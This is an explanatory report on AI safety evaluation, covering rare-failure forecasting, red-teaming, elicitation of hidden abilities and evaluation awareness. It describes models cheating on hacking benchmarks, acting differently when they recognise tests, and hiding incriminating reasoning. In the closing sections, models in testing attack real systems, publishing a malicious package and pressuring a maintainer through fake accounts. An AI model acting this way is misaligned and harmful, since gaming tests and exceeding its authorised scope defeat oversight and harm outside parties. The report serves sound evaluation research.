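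Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time by altering the model's internal activity to make a less safe copy, sampling from the copy, and correcting for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of an appearance. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Five hundred harmless answers from the original model would only give an upper bound of 6 in 1,000 on the probability of a harmful one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a less safe copy. It concentrates sampling on half-written answers that look likely to go wrong.

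Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. Eshra and colleagues used it to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a tendency to produce extremely long responses. The method splits a rare event into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the final event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. But a program generates the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are useful for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

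The forecasting method did less well in its most direct test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used it to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts flagged as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

One reason is that the scores may curve upwards away from the line. Another is that the test set may miss a kind of prompt that appears in deployment, as with the long conversations, though on a smaller scale. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts will contain no such attack almost nine times in ten, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the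 ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures fall near the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. A model could in principle get these results by leaking the password later in its reply, which the risk score does not cover. They checked for this with a 4-billion-parameter model in a version of the game, where training reduced leaks in longer replies from 388 of 8,064 to none. On the toxic prompts, their first training runs ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version kept those replies normal but reduced the squared error only by a factor of about three.

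## Can a red team find attacks that nobody has used yet?

A forecast fitted to ordinary questions is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will try, so AI developers also use red teams to actively search for failures. A red team can find attacks that the defenders had not thought of. Two AI models did so in a simulated company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute. But the organisers' choices can steer a red team back towards well-known attacks.

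### How the exercise narrows the search

Suppose a bank is about to release a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can move money between their accounts. The bank hires a red team and first sets the *scope*, which lists the systems the team may attack and the harms it should try to cause. If the scope covers only the chatbot's answers, the team will not look at the payment system behind it or at the staff who can read its logs. Majumdar and colleagues find such narrowing typical. Most AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it, most testing is in English, and most AI experts ignore attacks by insiders. Red-teaming also tends to start late, when the chatbot is finished and nobody is likely to ask whether it should be able to move money at all.

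The bank also decides how much access to give the team. The team might see only what a customer sees, or get the design documents and a version of the chatbot with its safeguards switched off. With little access, it can miss a flaw that a dishonest employee would find in an afternoon. Full access helps it find more, but some of its attacks may be impossible for an outsider.

The *attack budget* covers time, money and the number of attempts. A team with two weeks before the release date has a good reason to start with attacks that have worked elsewhere, because they produce findings quickly, while a new idea could take the whole two weeks and produce none.

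*Scoring* decides which attempts count as successes. A scoring program can recognise only the successes its author expected, and it may also give credit for the wrong thing. For *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. A model that looks up a solution hasn't discovered an attack, but an automatic scorer gives it the same mark as one that has. Strict instructions and the threat of automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

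Finally, the bank *fixes* what the team found and tests again. The easiest retest is to repeat the attacks in the team's report, but this can show only that those attacks no longer work. Defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who study them and adapt.

### What would never occur to the planners

Whoever writes a red team's scope can include only what comes to mind. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1987 essay on war games that a person, however rigorous the analysis, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

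Schelling meant this as an argument for games. Careful study could in principle teach most of what a game teaches, but a planner working alone is limited to the moves he or she can imagine, and an opponent can make one that the planner had never considered.

A red team can find new attacks only if it thinks separately from the developer. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on the blog A Horse of Peas, describes a 1964 debate at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which Schelling defended crisis games. His definition of a game required at least two centres of decision, neither "privy to the other's planning and arguing". A red team that works through the developer's list of forbidden answers hardly meets this definition, because the people who built the defences also chose the attacks. A team that picks its own targets and keeps its plans from the developer comes much closer.

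A red team that plans separately can still miss attacks if it thinks like the other side. The Naval War College's Orange players planned separately but still reasoned like American officers. AI red teams have a similar weakness. Majumdar and colleagues note that most employees who do this work know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. Two teams of such people will tend to overlook the same attacks.

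Schelling's point also applies to the red team, whose members cannot list attacks that would never occur to them. Recruiting attackers with different backgrounds lets the exercise find more attacks, but the exercise still cannot show that it has found them all.

### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can be new because of its method, because of what the attacker wants or is willing to lose, or because an old method has become cheap and fast. A red team needs different things to find each kind.

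A *new method* takes skill, time and freedom to explore. These are what a tight scope and a short budget take away.

A *new goal or tolerance for loss* may involve no new technique. Kamikaze pilots flew ordinary aircraft, but the plan was new because it required the pilot to die. A red team can easily represent such a change by rewriting its instructions, for example by telling its members to attack as if they did not mind getting caught. It is harder to notice that the old instructions assumed otherwise.

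The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. That may be true of established groups, but AI also enables attacks by people who could not have mounted one before, and they may not behave like professionals. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out. The AI may have made up the ransom address, and the attack left the victim's data unrecoverable. A company that planned to pay the ransom as a last resort, on the reasonable assumption that an extortionist wants to get paid, would have lost both its money and its data.

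To find an *old method made cheap and fast*, a red team needs arithmetic more than imagination. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to search a company's systems for a way in. The search succeeds one time in 100, and a success is worth $50,000 to the attacker. On average the search costs $4,000 and earns $500, so a red team could reasonably call the attack impractical. If software can do the same search for $50, the attack becomes profitable without any new technique. The attacker can also now afford to fail 99 times in 100, so a lower cost can change the tolerance for loss.

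### A network with no planted way in

AISI's test is the best recent evidence on new methods. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI model had completed an easier range representing a small, weakly defended company. The harder range, Zero Energy, had stronger security, and its designers planted no attack route, so nobody had a list of the attacks that would work. When designers do plant a route, the test shows whether an attacker can find something the designers already know about.

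*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a security company helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its design. The AI models' only objective was to take control of the fictional company's research systems, and they received no advice on how to do it. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

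| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The outcome depended heavily on which model attacked and how long it ran. An organisation that used only GPT-5.6 Sol as its red team would have concluded that the network was secure. One that used GPT-6 Astra but stopped each run after 24 hours would have missed at least half of the successes. AISI also thought that better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

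Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections. Automatic defences were running, but there were no staff to respond to alarms. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. This makes the result weaker evidence about well-defended networks, but the mistake illustrates Schelling's point, because specialists had built the network and reviewed its security without noticing the opening they had left.

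Zorz describes the models' techniques as new, but an attack that surprises a network's designers may already be known to others. A range with one narrow goal also cannot show how often AI models will invent methods that no human attacker has used.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced the unwanted behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates between models, or between one year and the next, mean very little.

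Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy. If 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on an old one, those figures don't show that the new treatment is better if researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. No competent medical study would make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies of AI red-teaming commonly make similar ones. A fair comparison requires attackers with comparable goals and working conditions, and judges who accurately apply a sound definition of success.

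The number of attempts is one such condition. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer in 5 percent of attempts and model B in 1 percent. A tester makes one attempt per request on A but fifty on B, and counts a request as a success if any attempt works. The measured success rate is 5 percent for A and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, for B. B looks nearly eight times worse than A, although it gives a harmful answer one-fifth as often per attempt.

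Comparing two models can mislead even when both get the same number of attempts. Suppose model C has a 10 percent chance of complying each time it receives any harmful request, while model D always complies with the same tenth of requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, both score 10 percent. With fifty attempts, where one success is enough, C scores more than 99 percent and D still scores 10. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that making a model's answers more random left the average success rate for a single attempt mostly unchanged, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how the successes were spread across requests.

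Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a safe model will appear to fail on about 39 percent of requests after fifty attempts at each.

A success rate is also a poor measure of novelty. A red team can reach a high rate with a thousand variations on one familiar attack, and a single success with a method nobody had seen before would barely change it. That success may matter far more than the others, because other attackers can copy the method once it is public.

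### Is red-teaming a performance?

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed AI red-teaming and found little agreement on its purpose, what teams should attack, or what should happen to their findings. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", which gives the appearance of safety without protecting anyone.

Majumdar and colleagues later made the complaint more specific. They object to treating red-teaming as a contest to collect clever ways of breaking a model, and want teams to ask what the developer did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. The work of Chouldechova and colleagues suggests another way an exercise can make a model look safer than it is. In the example of model B, a developer could cut the measured success rate from 39 percent to 1 percent by allowing one attempt per request instead of fifty,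 without making the model any less dangerous.

Defenders of red-teaming can answer that most of these faults are avoidable. A public exercise, such as the one at the DEF CON conference in 2023, brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. A bounty programme pays outsiders for each flaw they report, so the developer does not have to guess who will find one. The team can also keep attacking the product after release, which removes the two-week deadline and lets it try methods that did not exist at launch.

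Bounties and continued red-teaming are good ways to address the limits on who attacks and for how long. They do less about scope and scoring, because the organiser still decides which flaws earn a prize. Someone who can make more money by exploiting a flaw than by reporting it also has little reason to claim the bounty. Continued red-teaming cannot help people who are harmed by a failure before the team finds it.

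Red-teaming has also led to repairs. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that UK government departments had found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities with the help of advanced AI models.

### What attackers were doing in late 2026

Majumdar and colleagues remark that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The NCSC's evidence supports them. On 24 November 2026, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the agency said none were novel. Many attackers were using software designed for red teams.

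One attacker asked an AI model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The instructions were rudimentary, but within 90 minutes the AI had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's officials, who wrote that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

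This is novelty of the third kind, an old method made cheap and fast. The NCSC had predicted in an earlier forecast, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that until 2027 AI would improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It also called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period and expected skilled people to stay involved. Zero Energy makes that second prediction look less certain, although a simulated network without human defenders is an easier target than most that such attackers would choose.

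The failures behind the autumn attacks were mostly *unheeded*. Richard Horne, the agency's head, blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency believed that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In the summer of 2026, most organisations would therefore have benefited more from a technician fixing the problems found in the previous exercise than from a red team inventing new attacks.

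This evidence is biased, though, because the agency learns only about attacks that victims notice and report. It is least likely to have heard of quiet attacks that use new methods. Its officials said that AI-driven attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom software for each target. This makes the attackers harder to identify, but it does not require a new method.

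Attackers also have little reason to invent new attacks while old weaknesses remain open. As organisations close those weaknesses, attackers have more reason to invent, and the cost of doing so begins to matter. Zero Energy hints at that cost. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day and $168 to break into a network where nobody had planted a route.

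## Can tests find abilities that a model has not yet shown?

GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network depended on how long the testers let it run. Any capability evaluation covers one version of a model with a particular set of tools and budget. A model that scores low may later do what the test seemed to rule out, but people often read the score as a fact about the model itself.

Suppose a model fails a test of writing long computer programs. The model may lack the ability now and gain it later, when the developer trains it further or connects it to a tool that runs code. Or it may already have the ability but fail because the tester asked for the whole program at once instead of letting it work in stages. Testers can also miss an ability because nobody thought to test for it. They might test programming thoroughly but never check whether the model can identify anonymous writers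 by their style.

An ability that the tester failed to bring out is an untriggered failure, and one that nobody thought of is an unimagined failure. With an absent ability, the model lacked the ability when it was tested, so the test result was correct, and the mistake is to keep relying on that result after the model has changed.

The line between absent and hidden abilities is not sharp. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws it according to what a model can already produce before post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training is elicitation if it only makes that behaviour more reliable, and creation if it extends what the model can produce. But a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts can produce the solution in principle, and a tester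 who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly not see it.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

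The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a language test called Word in Context when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without those design changes, and it scored well above chance, so the obstacle had been scale rather than design.

Wei and colleagues also objected that their own examples could partly reflect strict grading, since gradual improvement can stay invisible until it is nearly complete if a grader accepts only a perfect answer. On six of the tasks, small models whose ordinary scores were flat did improve on a more sensitive measure. They thought grading was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because some multiple-choice tests showed jumps too.

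In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues made the objection much more strongly. In a passage quoted in *Emergence* (2025), they attributed the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric" and reported that the jumps disappeared under a smoother measure.

Suppose, for example, that a task has 100 steps, one wrong step makes the answer wrong, and the model gets each step right with probability *s*, independently of the others. The answer is then right with probability *s*¹⁰⁰.

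| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 95 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 90% |

The same improvement in a model can raise its score from 95 to 99 percent when graders give credit for each step, but from 0.6 to 37 percent when they give credit only for a fully correct answer.

The jump in usefulness is real even though accuracy per step improves smoothly. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one with five errors. At 95 percent accuracy per step, that person must ask about 170 times, on average, to get one correct program, while at 99 percent, three attempts will produce at least one about three times in four. The same holds for someone who wants the model's help with a weapon. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about what causes the jumps and whether people can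 predict them, not how large the consequences are.

A tester who sets 100 such problems to the model with 95 percent accuracy per step has a 55 percent chance of seeing no correct answer, but marking each step would show that the model is close. Forecasting how often the next model will succeed still requires a very precise estimate of its accuracy per step. If testers predict 98 percent, they will expect it to succeed 13 percent of the time. If it reaches 99 percent, its true success rate will be almost three times as high.

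Later work found jumps that remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at intermediate stages of training on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured the share of correct answers and used two scores that give partial credit. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures jumped once the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

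The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes inside models during a single training run, but they do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works. Partial credit is therefore worth using wherever a task allows it, but a flat score with partial credit does not prove that the ability is far off.

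### How much does elicitation change the result?

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. The calculation above suggests why it can matter so much. If the model with 95 percent accuracy is left unchanged but given a tool that lets it find and correct four out of five of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 99 percent, and its success on the whole task rises from 0.6 to 37 percent.

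Wei and colleagues describe an early example from arithmetic, in which researchers trained models to write down their intermediate working. This method began to help with eight-digit addition in models with 40 million parameters. The GPT-3 model that first managed three-digit sums without it was about 300 times as large. The comparison is rough, because the models came from different families and the training may have taught the method as well as bringing it out.

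Techniques can also fail on one model and work on the next. Prompting a model to reason in steps did not beat ordinary prompting until models had roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters. A tester who tried it on a smaller model and then dropped it from the test plan would have missed the gain in larger models.

Researchers have since tried to separate the model's contribution from the tester's. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found in 2024 that on some tasks the choice of elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds, the software that manages a model's tools and working steps. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were run with each scaffold on the same tasks under the same conditions. The paper argues that a published score reflects both what the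 model can do and what the scaffold lets it do.

More computing time helps on some tasks but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures this by letting a model finish a task, then working out what it would have scored on a smaller budget. This compares budgets using the same model and the same attempt. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose as attempts used more money and text. On a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some of its rivals, and spending more did not reliably help.

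*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with more inference compute, repeated submissions and a way of condensing earlier work to make room for more. Scores on a set of health questions still rose only weakly. The models may have lacked knowledge that more compute could not supply, or the automatic judge may have failed to recognise better answers. The study used one fairly simple scaffold and presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

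Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give a rough idea of the size of such gains. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Three times between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released a model together with a "Pro" version that uses more computing power for each answer. The Pro versions scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points higher, equal to about six to eleven weeks of progress at that rate. The uncertainty ranges within each pair overlap, so the individual differences are uncertain.

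Further training can add much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and it scores 133.1 on the index. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by training the same base model to reason at length before answering. R1 scores 139.7, and the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. This gain, 25 days after V3's release, equals almost six months of progress at the later rate. A tester who measured V3 accurately at New Year would have had an out-of-date result before the end of January.

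Bengio and colleagues find that improvements in AI models increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A test run soon after that training therefore covers less of what the finished product will be able to do.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If later training can add so much, testers need to estimate what a model could eventually do as well as what it can do now. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that potential from the amount of computing used in a model's initial training. Scores from before post-training are a poor guide, because a larger model sometimes scores lower than a smaller one. The researchers instead fit a curve near the top of the range of scores that post-trained models have reached with a given amount of computing. That curve rises much more consistently, and the researchers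 checked it against newly released models on difficult mathematics problems.

A tester can treat a model's distance below the curve as a warning. If a model scores 30 and the best models built with a similar amount of computing score 60, someone may well be able to close the gap without training a new model from scratch. But the curve is based on what developers have already achieved. It is drawn so that some models lie above it, and a new post-training method could move the whole curve.

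Epoch's index allows a more recent check. Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 models, each the highest scorer at its release, the last in June 2026. The line predicts a score of about 168 for 9 November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 for it. The central forecast was too low by about six points, or five months of progress.

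The score is at the very top of the interval, which is unusual but not enough to show that progress has sped up. Scores also get revised. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model 166 points, while the November newsletter listed it at 169, a three-point revision that is half the size of the prediction error.

Extending a trend past a change in training method produces a much larger error. Before models like R1, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Extending that older trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. Epoch has since confirmed that the slope changed, but the change would have been hard to see at the time. OpenAI's first reasoning model to lead the index, in September 2024, scored 136.6, within the older trend's range of roughly 127 to 138 for that date. Only the next one, three months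 later, was clearly outside the range. Claude Fable 5.2 may be a high point on the current line or an early point on a steeper one, and the next few models will show which.

Even with a perfect forecast of the index, a tester would not know which abilities to expect. Lee broke down GPT-6 Astra's result and found scores of 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

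Forecasts of an ability are more accurate when someone is already measuring it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models exploited at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks and expert assessments had given good reason to expect this level of skill. The article came out a day after OpenAI's report, so hindsight may have made the skill look more predictable than it was. Knowing that a model has such a skill is also different from knowing whether it will use it without permission.

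### Stronger elicitation, safety margins and retesting

The most direct way to look for hidden abilities is to test more thoroughly. Testers can try several scaffolds, allow long runs, train the model on similar tasks and switch off its safeguards. The results above suggest that a test without these steps can be badly misleading. But if testers still don't find an ability, that shows only that they couldn't find it with the methods and money they had. After release, thousands of users may spend months on the same problem, and some will use methods that did not exist at the time of the test. A model that recognises the test may also perform below its ability, and more computing time will not necessarily correct that.

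A safety margin allows for some of this. The developer decides which score would be dangerous and takes precautions at a lower one. If it retests every three months and the trend is 14 index points a year, scores would rise by 3.5 points between tests. A margin of four points would cover that rise, but not DeepSeek's gain of 6.6 points in 25 days. A margin of seven would have covered DeepSeek's gain, but it amounts to half a year of progress, and a developer who has to hold back harmless models for that long will be under pressure to reduce the margin.

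For long tasks, developers should set their safety margin on the error rate per step, because a margin set on whole answers can look large even when one modest improvement would use it up. In the 100-step task again, suppose the developer considers a success rate of 20 percent dangerous. A model that completes the task 0.6 percent of the time already gets 95 percent of the steps right, and it would reach the limit at 98.4 percent.

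A developer can check for abilities that were absent in the first test by repeating the evaluation each time it trains the model further, adds a tool or raises the computing budget. This only works if the developer knows about the change. When a company publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, other people can train the model further without telling anyone. Users can also connect a model to tools that the developer has never seen.

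Outside testers have little time even when the developer makes the change itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version. This case concerns safeguards, not abilities, but outside testers would face the same difficulty after a late change to a model's training or tools.

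All three remedies start from a list of abilities to test, so they do little to reveal an ability that is not on the list. As a partial answer, Wei and colleagues point to dozens of existing tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance, and call them prime candidates for the next sudden gains. Repeating failed tests on every new model takes little effort, and it is how researchers discovered that PaLM could do Word in Context. But this only works for abilities that somebody has already written a test for, and Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks that the models of 2022 could perform.

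## What happens when an AI system recognises a test, or takes reality for one?

Developers need to know what a model *will* do as well as what it can do. For example, an AI agent that gets stuck on a task might stop, or it might break a rule to finish. A test can show which it will do only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use. Unlike a torpedo, a language model can react to being tested, because the text it is given may include signs that the situation is staged, and those signs can change what it does.

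*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It makes the test results misleading only if the model also behaves differently. A driver, for example, can know that an examiner is in the car and still drive as usual.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests. It causes harm at rate *t* in those runs and at rate *u* in the others. The measured rate of harm is *at* + (1 − *a*)*u*, which is lower than *u* by *a*(*u* − *t*). This error is zero if the model never recognises a test or if recognition does not change its behaviour.

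Suppose *u* is 10 percent and *t* is zero. A model that recognises one test run in ten will score 9 percent, and a successor that recognises nine in ten will score 1 percent. The successor looks nine times safer, although both models are equally dangerous when they don't detect a test.

### Three ways to measure recognition

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and another AI model simulated the outside world. The researchers watched for supply-chain attacks on outsiders, in which a model plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

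The easiest evidence to collect is the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. In this text, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as it should) in 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment. Neither figure is necessarily the true rate at which the model recognised the test. A model may respond to a clue without writing about it, and a later question may prompt a guess that played no part in its earlier behaviour.

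A model's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the question described the reply as a private note.

A third method uses a second program to translate the numbers inside the network into a short description. In one long run, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, but at 44 of those steps the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations sometimes include made-up details.

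Models vary widely in how often they recognise a test. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent of runs, and each of the other six models in fewer than 10 percent. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness.

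The chain of thought may also become a poorer source of evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at telling tests from real use, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Why a lower score may not mean a safer model

Järviniemi and colleagues separate two kinds of recognition because the two distort test results in opposite directions. A model that identifies an alignment test may behave better than it would in use, which makes it look too safe. If it instead believes its surroundings are simulated, it may attack them more freely and look too dangerous.

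| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on outsiders | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
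| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, so it might attack where there were fewer of them. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason a developer would hope for. But the Claude models released after Mythos 5 also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the newer models' lower scores to better alignment.

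Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra recognised OpenAI's test as a check on its conduct and took AISI's for a harmless simulation, or whether the tests measured different things.

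Results also depend on the test's design. In a similar simulation at Anthropic, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs, compared with the 1 percent of runs in AISI's simulation that included an attempt to deliver an attack. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

### Tests that reached real systems

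In the summer of 2026, testers discovered the reverse error, in which models treated real people and companies as part of an exercise.

UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with their safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately turned on. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

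In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created several fake accounts to press that person to approve it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. AISI was in effect relying on the models to work out where the exercise ended.

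Anthropic's own tests relied on a different assumption, that the exercise was sealed off. On 30 July, Anthropic announced it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions had said there was no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected.

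The search for incidents missed a set of runs, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

All four incidents occurred in "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used a leaked password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's.

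In the other two incidents, the models lost their targets, and the designers had given them no working way to quit. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a second set-up mistake had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to quit seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

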